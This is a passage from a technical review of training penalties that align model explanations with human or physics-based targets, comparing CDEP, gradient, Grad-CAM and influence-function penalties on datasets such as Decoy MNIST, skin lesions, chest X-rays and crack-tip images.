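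The advantage largely depends on fixing those layers. When Rieger and colleagues trained all layers on Decoy MNIST, CDEP used 0.068 GB of memory and took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 0.046 GB and 11.2 seconds for the input-gradient penalty. Erion and colleagues reran the code on skin images while training the whole network, and CDEP was slower and used more memory than either input gradients or expected gradients. They agree that CDEP is efficient when there are only a few groups to penalise, most of the network is fixed and its layers have decomposition rules. Scoring each of d features separately would take d extra forward passes.

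### Skin lesions, coloured digits and text

The main test of CDEP uses 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, of which 2,282 are malignant. About half of the benign images include a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can use the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by colour, set the target attribution for the patches to zero, and trained only the final layers of a pre-trained network. They measured AUC, the probability that the network scores a random malignant image above a random benign one.

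| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| No penalty, patched images removed from training | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients impedes the learning of relevant features, but their evidence is weak. Because of memory limits, they ran the input-gradient penalty with batches of 16 images, a very low learning rate and little tuning. A penalty weight close to zero would have roughly matched the unpenalised network, so their much lower score suggests a poor setup. Friedrich and colleagues also used batches of 16 and found almost no loss of accuracy on skin images, with 88.1% under the input-gradient penalty and 88.4% without it.

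The comparison with removing the patched images matters more in practice. Removal requires the same knowledge of where the patches are, needs no special loss and comes within 0.01 of CDEP. The penalty also didn't stop the network from using another shortcut. Doctors photograph malignant lesions next to a ruler more often than benign ones (about 13% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones by a rough count), and the networks with and without CDEP both learned to use the rulers.

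CDEP has a clearer advantage when the shortcut is a property such as colour rather than a region of the image. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in the training images, and the test images have inverted colours. A mask over the digit would hide its shape as well as its colour. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of randomly chosen single pixels, which can carry colour but not shape, and left those of pixel groups unpenalised. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%. Accuracy stayed at 0.2% with the input-gradient penalty and reached only 10% with expected gradients, the level of random guessing, because the network gave the same answer for every image. At 31%, the network still depends heavily on colour, and converting the images to greyscale would solve this artificial problem completely. On ordinary Decoy MNIST, all three penalties gave accuracies between 97%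 and 99%.

Rieger and colleagues also planted shortcuts in film reviews, for instance by letting "he" appear only in negative reviews and "she" only in positive ones. On test reviews with these pronouns, CDEP raised accuracy from 64.2% to 78.0%. They also used the loss to increase a feature's importance. A model trained to predict reoffending wrongly flagged 47% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of white ones. Training it to give race and its interactions more weight reduced these rates to 39% and 20%, without lowering accuracy. Hiding race from the model reduced the rate for black defendants only to 44%.

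### Perturbation methods and subset-based constraints

Perturbation methods change the input and observe the output. SHAP defines a feature's attribution as the average change in the output when the feature joins a random selection of the others. An exact calculation covers every possible selection, about a million for 20 features. According to Shao and colleagues, LIME is too slow for training, and its sampling of altered inputs makes it unstable. These methods are therefore more common as checks on a trained model than as guided methods.

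A method from February 2026 makes perturbation usable by separating the search from the gradient. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, divide an image into 50 regions and look for the small set of regions that best supports the prediction. If V is the set of all regions and y the correct label, a subset S has the score

$$F(S) = p(y \mid x_S) + 1 - p(y \mid x_{V \setminus S})$$

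Here $x_S$ is the image with only S visible, and $x_{V \setminus S}$ is the image with S hidden. The score is high if S is enough for the prediction and the rest of the image is not. A greedy search adds up to ten regions, one at a time, and the order in which it adds them ranks them by importance.

The penalty has two parts. If the top region lies mostly outside the annotated object, the deviation loss adds that region's own score. For every lower-ranked region outside the object, the redundancy loss adds any increase in F that the region caused. Neither part penalises background regions that the search did not select. The ranking is not differentiable, so training treats it as fixed and differentiates only the model's probabilities on the masked images.

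The search still takes a lot of compute. A plain greedy version would score up to 455 subsets per image, with two masked images for each subset. Chen and colleagues run the search only every tenth training step and only on images that the model already classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with three networks on two collections of photographs. It was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning in all six cases, by 0.4 to 14.7 percentage points. In the case with the largest gain, a penalty on input gradients did almost as well (55.7% accuracy against 55.9%). They also ran two controls that used the same object masks only to replace the backgrounds of training images. Their method had the highest average accuracy, 68.6% compared with 67.6% and 67.4%, but it was more accurate than both controls in only three of the six cases. When they checked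 the trained models with attribution methods not used in training, attributions fell on the object more often than after ordinary fine-tuning in five of six comparisons.

In a single training run, the same method raised the success rate of an AI agent that clicks on phone screens from 84.6% to 89.2%. All the reported success rates are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the test set had 65 tasks and the agent succeeded on three more of them.

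Because the penalty acts on the model's output for altered images, it comes closer than a gradient does to measuring what the model relies on. But the altered images are mostly blank, so a model could lower the deviation loss partly by becoming less confident when shown only a patch of background, without changing how it uses that background in a complete photograph. Chen and colleagues caution that agreement between attributions and masks doesn't prove causal reliance.

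### Influence functions

The methods above treat the trained model as fixed and ask how its output depends on the input. An influence function asks how a prediction would change if a training example had been slightly different. For a training example z with input x, and a test example, it is

$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to every pair of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. Shao and colleagues replace its inverse with the identity matrix and drop the test example, which isn't available during training. What remains is $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z)$, which describes how a change in the input would alter the model's next training step. Their penalty multiplies this quantity by the input gradient and the mask,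 then squares the product:

$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_d \big(A_{nd}\, I_{nd}\, G_{nd}\big)^2$$

I is the simplified influence and G is the input gradient. The product is zero whenever the input gradient is zero, so the method has the same saturation problem as input gradients. Shao and colleagues also allow mask entries of −1 for features that the model should favour, but squaring removes the sign, so the formula as printed penalises those features too.

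To test reliance on captions, they trained a network to tell horses from dogs in photographs where a caption in the corner often gave the answer. A model that uses the animal should lose little accuracy when the marked captions are scrambled. With the captions scrambled, accuracy was 71% without a penalty, 81% with the input-gradient penalty and 84% with their influence penalty. The same model should lose a lot of accuracy when everything except the captions is scrambled. Accuracy was then 74%, 65% and 76% respectively, so by this test the influence penalty did not reduce dependence on the captions. On images of diseased leaves, the influence penalty did better than the input-gradient penalty on both tests.

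Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that a training example's influence fades as training continues. In deep networks, this limits how well even a full influence function predicts the effect of removing an example and retraining. The added training time is also uncertain. Shao and colleagues report 9 minutes of training on Decoy MNIST, compared with 7 for input gradients. Friedrich and colleagues measured about twice the time of input gradients, and had to cap the penalty to keep training stable.

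### Six methods on the same data

Friedrich and colleagues compared penalties on input gradients, Grad-CAM, contextual decomposition and influence functions. They also included two methods that do not penalise wrong reasons. HINT rewards high Grad-CAM scores on the relevant region, and the counterexample method adds copies of the training images with the shortcut randomised. Their paper uses "IG" for input gradients, although elsewhere it often means integrated gradients.

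Besides accuracy, they report a "wrong reason" score, WR:

$$\text{WR} = \frac{\text{sum}\big(b_\alpha(\text{norm}^{+}(E)) \circ M\big)}{\text{sum}(M)}$$

The mask M marks the irrelevant region. The function norm⁺ sets negative attributions to zero and rescales the others to between 0 and 1. The function $b_\alpha$ then sets values above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. WR is therefore the share of the irrelevant region that the attribution highlights. Friedrich and colleagues calculated it with three attribution methods for every network, so most of the scores come from non-guided methods.

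| Method | Accuracy, Decoy MNIST | Accuracy, Decoy Fashion-MNIST | WR by input gradients | WR by Grad-CAM | WR by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
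| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

On Decoy MNIST, the penalties on input gradients and Grad-CAM each brought the WR score close to zero when it was measured with the penalised method, but LIME still highlighted about a third of the square. A low score from the penalised method therefore greatly overstates the improvement. The scores from the other methods also fell, and together with the higher accuracy on shifted test data, this suggests that the networks did rely less on the square. Attribution methods can also miss a shortcut. In one example, Grad-CAM did not highlight the square in the unpenalised network, although the network's accuracy showed that it was using the square.

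On skin images the evidence is much less favourable. The Grad-CAM penalty cut WR, measured by Grad-CAM, from 35.2% to 0.9%, and accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues see the lower score as proof that the method is useful. They also tested the networks on benign images with and without patches, keeping the malignant images the same. Accuracy was higher with patches by 4.6 percentage points for the unpenalised network, 3.9 points with the Grad-CAM penalty and 6.1 points with the input-gradient penalty, even though the input-gradient penalty had halved WR measured by input gradients. Patched images might be easier for other reasons, but these figures give little sign that the networks stopped using the patches.

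Friedrich and colleagues also tried imperfect annotations. On Decoy MNIST, masks that covered only half of each square worked almost as well as complete ones for the input-gradient penalty, CDEP and the influence penalty. The counterexample method lost most of its benefit because half of the square remained in the added images. In another test, they switched on each method only after 50 passes of ordinary training, when the network already depended on the squares. The network recovered with every method except CDEP and the influence penalty.

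The most revealing test used masks over an arbitrary small rectangle that contained neither the square nor the digit. These masks carry no useful information, so they should not change accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points with the input-gradient penalty and fell by an average of 22.1 points with the influence penalty, though the influence penalty's results varied greatly between runs. With CDEP, accuracy rose by 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 points from correct masks, so most of CDEP's gain on this dataset did not depend on marking the right region.

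## Deciding which explanations count as implausible

It was easy to set the target of an explanation penalty in Decoy MNIST because the researchers had placed the grey squares themselves. In most real data, nobody knows what a correct attribution looks like. An annotator can say where the dog is in a photograph, but not how much of the prediction each patch of fur should account for. Dembinsky and colleagues add that even an accurate outline of an object may not match the evidence a network uses to recognise it. Whoever sets the target must therefore decide what to mark and how to turn the marks into numbers.

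### Marks made by people and by rules

For images, the most precise target is a pixel mask that follows the outline of the object. Masks are slow to draw, and in medicine they require a specialist. Bounding boxes are much quicker, but a box around a lesion also encloses healthy tissue. Both masks and boxes leave out useful context. For example, a mask over a bicycle excludes its rider, even though a rider is a good clue that the picture contains a bicycle.

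For text, the usual target is a set of highlighted words. Highlighting them roughly doubled the annotators' time in Zaidan and colleagues' study of film reviews. Highlights also depend on the instructions. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) discusses e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators received different highlighting instructions for each of these labels, so the pattern of highlights can reveal the label. A model trained on both the full sentences and the highlighted words could classify nearly every pair from the highlights alone, and Carton and colleagues think this leak is probably the reason.

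Some researchers avoid new annotation by reusing labels from another task. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) takes a dataset in which people had already tagged the names of persons, places and organisations, and turns the tags into rationales for a new question, such as whether a sentence mentions a person. This takes almost no extra effort, but it only works when the old labels answer the new question.

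Using a rule to find a known artefact also takes little effort. Rieger and colleagues located the coloured patches in skin photographs by their colour. For text, the rule can be a word list. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes an earlier method by Liu and Avci that sets the target to 1 for known toxic words and 0 for words that name a social identity. The list ignores context, so an insult gets a target of 1 even when the writer quotes it to complain about it. Rules also miss any artefact nobody has thought of, like the rulers in the skin photographs.

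### Targets made by other models

Another model can produce the target instead. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects in photographs without training on the task at hand. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From Attribution to Action* that SAM's masks were sometimes fragmented, almost empty or in the wrong place. In one photograph of dogs, SAM mostly outlined the surroundings.

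Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on four collections of photographs to match their Grad-CAM heatmaps to different targets. One target was the brightness of each pixel, and another came from the team's own method, ALIGN.

| Target for the heatmap | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 80.3% | 99.95% | 81.8% |
| SAM masks | 85.5% | 77.7% | 99.80% | 79.7% |
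| Pixel brightness | 86.9% | 78.8% | 99.86% | 80.1% |
| ALIGN's learned masks | 86.9% | 80.2% | 99.98% | 82.5% |

Hong and colleagues write that the SAM and brightness targets improved on training without a target, but in their results accuracy was lower with SAM on all four datasets and with brightness on three. Brightness does not indicate where the object is, yet it gave higher accuracy than SAM's masks on all four datasets and equalled ALIGN on VOC2007. Accuracy differences of this size are therefore weak evidence of whether a target marks the right region, which is why other researchers have run controls with random annotations.

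ALIGN learns its masks with a second network, the masker, which takes turns with the classifier during training. For an image x with correct label y, the masker produces a mask M(x) with values between 0 and 1, and tries to bring this difference close to 1:

$$f_y(x \odot M(x)) - f_y(x \odot (1 - M(x)))$$

The first term is the classifier's confidence when given only the region the mask keeps, and the second is its confidence when given only the rest. Two more terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier is then trained to predict the label and to match its heatmap to the mask.

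This needs no annotator, but the masker learns which regions matter only from the labels and the classifier. If the classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a mask over the water will produce a large difference, and the penalty will then reinforce the classifier's use of the water. The results on shifted test data are mixed, as this would suggest. When Hong and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in eight of the 12 possible combinations and less accurate than ordinary training in the other four. Tested on Caltech101, it reached 96.6% after training on LabelMe, compared with 90.0% for ordinary training, but only 65.8% after training on SUN09, compared with 73.4%.

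For text, a large language model can supply the target explanations for training a small one. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* tests this on requests to banks and digital assistants, which a classifier must sort into dozens of similar categories. The paper applies LIME to a large model and finds that the resulting explanations tend to highlight keywords that similar categories share. In a request to check an alarm, "alarm" is a plausible word to highlight, but it also appears in requests to set one. The word "check" separates the two categories. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way most often confused the categories that shared the most keywords, so a target built from those keywords could make the confusion worse.

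To fix this, they show the large model the full list of categories before measuring how each word affects the probability of the correct one. They combine these scores with LIME scores and with integrated gradients from an ordinarily trained copy of the small model. The penalty is the squared error between the combined scores and the small model's own attribution. With all the training data for the banking requests, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.5%. On requests altered to contain another category's keywords, it rose from 70.3% to 85.0%. However, they chose which categories to mix using their own method's scores, which probably favours their method.

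With five training examples per category, the combined target raised accuracy from 74.0% to 78.6%. A target consisting only of the small model's integrated gradients raised it to 79.1%. That target contains no outside knowledge about which words matter, so at least some of the benefit must come from something else.

### What a mark means

Suppose a review reads "Superb film, wonderful acting" and a model gives it a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the model sees only "superb", the probability is 0.93. If "superb" is deleted and the rest remains, it is 0.92. The word is then almost sufficient for the prediction but far from necessary, because "wonderful" can replace it. Researchers measure the two properties with two differences:

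$$\text{sufficiency} = f_y(x) - f_y(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f_y(x) - f_y(x \setminus r)$$

Here r is the text of the rationale and x \ r is the input without it. In the example, sufficiency is 0.02 and comprehensiveness is 0.03. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means the rationale is sufficient.

In a positive film review, an annotator who wants only enough evidence to justify the label can stop at "superb", while one who wants all the evidence has to mark "wonderful" too. Some annotators also mark words that are merely typical of positive reviews, such as "laughed", although people laugh at bad films as well. The penalty uses only the resulting ones and zeros, which don't record which standard the annotator followed. If the annotator stopped at "superb" and the penalty treats every unmarked word as forbidden, it will penalise the model for using "wonderful".

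Whether the model may use unmarked features is a separate choice. In Ross and colleagues' method, the annotator marks what is irrelevant, and the model may use everything else. With an object mask, the penalty usually falls on everything outside the object. This rightly discourages the model from using a grey square in the corner, but it also discourages it from using helpful context. Rao and colleagues point out that classification is harder for a model that can't use context. Annotators can't tell from a photograph alone whether a rider should count as evidence for a bicycle, because that depends on where people will use the model.

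Hong and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the size of a mask matters. On data like the training data, the best possible predictor that uses only some of an object's features can never have a lower expected squared error than the best one that uses all of them, and its error is higher if the omitted features carry further information about the label. A mask that is too small can therefore reduce accuracy, while one that is too large lets the model keep using background that may change in new data.

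Annotators also disagree. HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, has highlights from several people for each post. Kamp and colleagues trained language models with a penalty on attention weights, using either every word that anyone had highlighted (the union) or only the words that everyone had highlighted (the intersection). The union mostly gave better results. Of the 14 tasks, HateXplain with the union gained most from the penalty for two of the four models, while HateXplain with the intersection gained least for a third model, BERT. These results come from only one dataset, with three training runs per setting, but they suggest that words highlighted by only some annotators still carry useful information.

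### Which rationales a model can learn from

Carton and colleagues studied which properties of rationales help a model learn. In their two-part model, an extractor selects words and a predictor uses them to choose the label. An extra loss compares the selected words with a human rationale. This loss penalises an explicit selection instead of an attribution, but the same questions arise about using the human rationale as the target.

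In the first experiment, BERT was trained on full texts and then tested on only the words in the human rationales. On MultiRC, a test of reading comprehension, accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the rationales directed the model to the right evidence and away from distractions. Accuracy was almost unchanged on FEVER, a test of fact checking. On e-SNLI it fell from 90% to 74%, although a model trained on the same rationales was nearly perfectly accurate. BERT had never seen such fragments in training, and unfamiliar input can lower accuracy even if the rationale contains all the evidence. These scores therefore partly measure how well the model handles incomplete text.

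Next, they randomly removed words from the MultiRC rationales. The advantage over the full text disappeared once about 40% of the words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. For a model that sees only the selected text, leaving out evidence is therefore worse than including too much. On the other two datasets, a selection had to contain over 90% of the rationale to help at all.

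About 26% of the MultiRC rationales led BERT to the wrong answer, but BERT answered 27% of those questions correctly when given the full text. A rationale can mislead by leaving out evidence. In an example from FEVER, the claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The rationale omits the sentence stating that the company belongs to Wanda Group, and BERT accepts the claim.

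Carton and colleagues then changed the training in four ways. They gave extra weight to rationale words that the extractor missed, and had it select whole sentences instead of single words. They also let the predictor see the full text with the selected words tagged, so that it could still use evidence the extractor missed. Finally, they tried training the extractor only on rationales that led to the correct answer.

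| Training | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Extractor trained to match rationales | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best combination of changes | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

Training the model simply to match the rationales worked worse than ignoring them on two of the three datasets. The best combination beat ordinary training on all three, although the gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the last row gives the best of 72 variants on MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 on e-SNLI. On MultiRC, the extractor in the best model found 78% of the rationale words, compared with 53% when it was trained simply to match the rationales, but the share of its selected words that belonged to the rationale rose only from 42% to 45%. This fits the earlier finding that omissions do the most harm.

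Training only on the apparently useful rationales did not help, and it reduced accuracy on two of the datasets. Carton and colleagues suggest that this left too little training data. Another possible reason is that sufficiency is a poor guide to which rationales help, as Kamp and colleagues found. Their models tended to be more accurate on examples where the surrounding words contributed a lot, although they had expected the penalty to work best when the rationale was sufficient on its own.

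Their results also depended heavily on the model and task. On average, the penalty improved the four models on six to eight of the 14 tasks, but many of those improvements were not consistent across training runs. The clearest gain was for BERT in recognising arguments on topics absent from the training data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

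### Measuring the distance from the target

Even with a perfect box, the penalty depends on how it measures the difference between the box and the heatmap. For example, a box might cover four cells, of which the object fills two. A uniform target assigns 0.25 to each cell in the box and 0 to every cell outside. Three invented heatmaps, each with a total attribution of 1, show how the common measures differ. The "focused" heatmap has all its attribution on the object, the "spread" one has it distributed evenly across the box, and the "leaking" one has a fifth of it on a cell outside the box.

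| | Focused | Spread | Leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution on the two object cells | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Attribution on the two other cells in the box | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 |
| Attribution outside the box | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Absolute error | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cosine distance | 0.29 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ranking loss | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Share outside the box | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

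The squared error is 0.25 for the focused heatmap, because each of the four cells differs from its target by 0.25. It is 0.21 for the leaking heatmap, so a model that uses some background receives a lower penalty than one that uses only the object. The absolute error is the same for both. Both measures are lowest when half the attribution falls on the background inside the box.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between heatmap and target, so it depends on the pattern of the attribution but not its overall size. It ranks the leaking heatmap below the focused one, but still ranks the spread one highest. The ranking loss in the table compares each cell inside the box with each cell outside it, and adds the difference whenever the outside cell scores higher. It ignores exact values, which suits annotators who can say that one region matters more than another but not by how much.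 However, it still requires every cell in the box to outscore the background, so it penalises the leaking heatmap for its two empty cells.

The share-outside loss is the simplest to interpret:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i M_i A_i^{+}}{\sum_i A_i^{+}}$$

The mask $M_i$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $A_i^{+}$ is the positive part of the attribution of cell i. The loss is zero for any heatmap that stays inside the box, so the prediction loss determines which cells within the box the model uses. This suits a box known to be too large. It is less suitable for an exact outline if the model should use the whole object, because a heatmap on only one corner of the object also has a loss of zero. The loss also ignores negative attribution, so a model can still use background as evidence against a class.

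### Boxes on everyday photographs

Rao and colleagues compared four such losses on two large sets of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. Their Energy loss is the negative of the share of attribution inside the box, which differs from the share-outside loss only by a constant. Their L1 loss is the mean absolute error against a target of 1 everywhere in the box. They also tested a generalised version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, which squares the attribution outside the box, and a cross-entropy loss that rewards attribution inside the box but doesn't restrict it elsewhere.

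They trained each combination of network, attribution method, layer and loss with three penalty weights, then kept every version that no other version beat on both classification and localisation, so the comparison does not depend on one choice of weight. The Energy loss consistently gave the best trade-off between F1 and the share of attribution inside the box. The L1 loss did best on intersection over union, the area where box and heatmap overlap divided by the total area they cover. Both results are nearly circular, since each loss did best on the score that most resembles it. Photographs with exact object outlines provide better evidence. Of the attribution inside the box, a larger share fell on the object itself with the Energy loss than with the L1 loss, as the four-cell example would suggest, although neither loss used the outlines in training.

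The Energy loss also worked with imprecise boxes. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50% during training, results with the Energy loss hardly changed, but results with the L1 loss clearly worsened. Annotating 25 images, 1% of the VOC training set, was enough to raise the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Annotating 10% of the images worked almost as well as annotating all of them.

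Better localisation generally came with somewhat lower F1, though some networks improved on both. These test photographs resemble the training photographs, so context that helped in training still helps. Rao and colleagues therefore also used Waterbirds-100, in which every land bird in the training images appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. They provided boxes for 1% of the training images. To check that the boxes determined what the model learned, they also had it classify the background, with the region outside the box as the target.

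| Training | Birds: waterbirds on land | Birds: all images | Backgrounds: waterbirds on land | Backgrounds: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

These accuracies do not depend on any attribution method, so they are evidence that the penalty changed what the models relied on. The change was limited, because the model trained with the Energy loss still misclassified 44% of waterbirds on land, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

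### One box for each abnormality

A chest X-ray may show several abnormalities, each in a different place. If the target combines the boxes for all of them, an explanation for an enlarged heart is rewarded for highlighting a lung lesion. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, avoid this by computing a separate Grad-CAM heatmap for each abnormality and comparing it only with that abnormality's boxes. When several radiologists marked the same abnormality, they use the union of the boxes.

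They chose a share-outside loss because, as the four-cell example illustrates, a penalty that rewards filling the box would teach the model to spread its evidence over healthy tissue. Before calculating the share, they scale each heatmap from 0 to 1 and drop all values below 0.5, so the loss depends only on the strongest evidence. They average the loss within each abnormality and then across abnormalities, which prevents common ones from dominating.

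Faruqui and Dubey trained four networks to recognise 14 abnormalities in 15,000 X-rays. The table compares the results for penalty weights of 0 and 1. Mean average precision measures how well a network ranks images with an abnormality above those without it.

| Network | Share of attribution inside the boxes | F1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
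| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

Most of the improvement in localisation appeared at a weight of just 0.1, which raised the share for EfficientNet-B1 from 0.140 to 0.553. The heatmaps shifted substantially, while classification changed little and mostly improved. But each figure comes from a single training run, so another run might reverse some of the small differences in F1.

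The evidence about what the model relies on is even weaker. Grad-CAM produced both the penalty and the localisation score, and Faruqui and Dubey caution that better alignment does not establish causal faithfulness. The test X-rays come from the same collection as the training X-rays, so accuracy on them can't show whether the model has stopped using a shortcut. The coarse heatmaps also limit the method, because some boxes are much smaller than one Grad-CAM cell and can score close to zero even when the heatmap is visibly near the right structure.

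### Whether plausibility should be the aim

Jacovi and Goldberg object to all targets based on human judgement. A rationale explains the correct label, but people also need to understand the model's mistakes. An evaluation based on correct labels reflects what people think the model should do, so it rewards plausibility. Their objection is about evaluating explanations, but it applies more strongly to a penalty, because a penalty changes the explanations themselves.

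The objection applies even when explanations help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the system when it was right and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its predictions.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how training on human rationales could conceal a bad reason. Its example uses a two-part model like Carton and colleagues', whose selector has learned to imitate human highlights. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass on "disappointed", which a person would have highlighted. The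 highlight is faithful to the predictor, which does use "disappointed", but it doesn't show the reader the role of "Iran".

One could reply that a target can come from knowledge of what causes the thing to be predicted, rather than from what people find convincing. The best example is Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*. Their network finds the tip of a fatigue crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how each point on the surface has moved. An ordinarily trained network mostly uses the path of the crack, where the measurements often contain errors. But fracture mechanics gives an equation for the stress field around a crack tip, and Talies and colleagues fitted it to each measurement to calculate where the informative region should be, so no annotator had to mark it.

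The experiment used ten networks for each of four target heatmaps, plus ten trained without a penalty. One physical target was 1 where the calculated stress exceeded a threshold and 0 elsewhere, while the other decreased gradually as the stress fell. The two misleading targets directed the heatmap to corners of the image. The penalised networks trained normally for 30 passes through the data, then for 370 with a cosine penalty on heatmaps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM.

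The segmentation loss measures error on the labelled validation data. For new experiments without labels, Talies and colleagues report reliability, the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected patch. To test faithfulness, they delete the highest-scoring parts of the input first and track how quickly the prediction worsens. A lower deletion score indicates a more faithful explanation.

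| Target | Segmentation loss | Reliability on the most different data | Deletion score before and after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, yes or no | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| Stress field, gradual | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Misleading, one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Misleading, two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| No penalty | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 (unchanged) |

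Both physical targets gave a lower segmentation loss than ordinary training and improved the deletion score, whereas the misleading targets worsened that score. This is good evidence that the content of the target mattered, and that a well-chosen target can make explanations more faithful as well as more plausible. It doesn't refute Jacovi and Goldberg's claim that nobody can supply labels for faithfulness, because the stress field describes the metal and not the network, so Talies and colleagues had to measure faithfulness separately.

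The results on the most different data are harder to interpret. The yes-or-no target was the most reliable, but the gradual target did worse than no penalty at all and varied widely between runs, although both were based on the same physics. A correct causal theory was therefore not enough, because the results also depended heavily on how the researchers converted it into numbers. Reliability is also a weak test, because a single patch in the wrong place counts as a success.

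Few tasks have an equation that specifies where the evidence should be. Talies and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that would benefit are hard to find in practice, partly because little expert knowledge can be turned into a target without someone marking examples by hand.

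## Penalties that need no annotated examples

Without annotations, an engineer can penalise the form of an explanation, such as how jagged a heatmap is or how many steps a person would need to imitate the model. Such a penalty contains little or no information about which features the model should use, but it can make the model easier for people to understand. Most experiments test this indirectly, by measuring some property of the explanations.

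### Smoothness, graph and sparsity priors

Erion and colleagues applied three such penalties to attributions from expected gradients, their sampled version of integrated gradients. For images, they assumed that neighbouring pixels should matter about equally, and penalised the total variation:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j} \big|\phi^{\ell}_{i+1,j} - \phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\big| + \big|\phi^{\ell}_{i,j+1} - \phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\big|$$

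Here $\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}$ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j of image ℓ. Four neighbouring attributions of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 have a total variation of 0.9. Reordering them as 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 reduces it to 0.3. The reverse order, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, also gives 0.3, so the penalty is the same whether the high values fall on the object or on the background.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the smoothness penalty reduced test accuracy from 93% to 85%. The drop was this large partly because Erion and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. When they added strong random noise to the test images, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. When they allowed accuracy to fall by only 1%, the gain under noise was modest. The same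 penalty on plain gradients did not produce this robustness to noise.

The results under noise show that the penalty changed the network's outputs as well as its heatmaps. But a network whose output varies slowly from pixel to pixel should resist pixel noise even if it is no easier to understand. The evidence that the heatmaps became clearer consists of example images.

The graph penalty is for features with known relationships:

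$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i,j} W_{i,j}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$$

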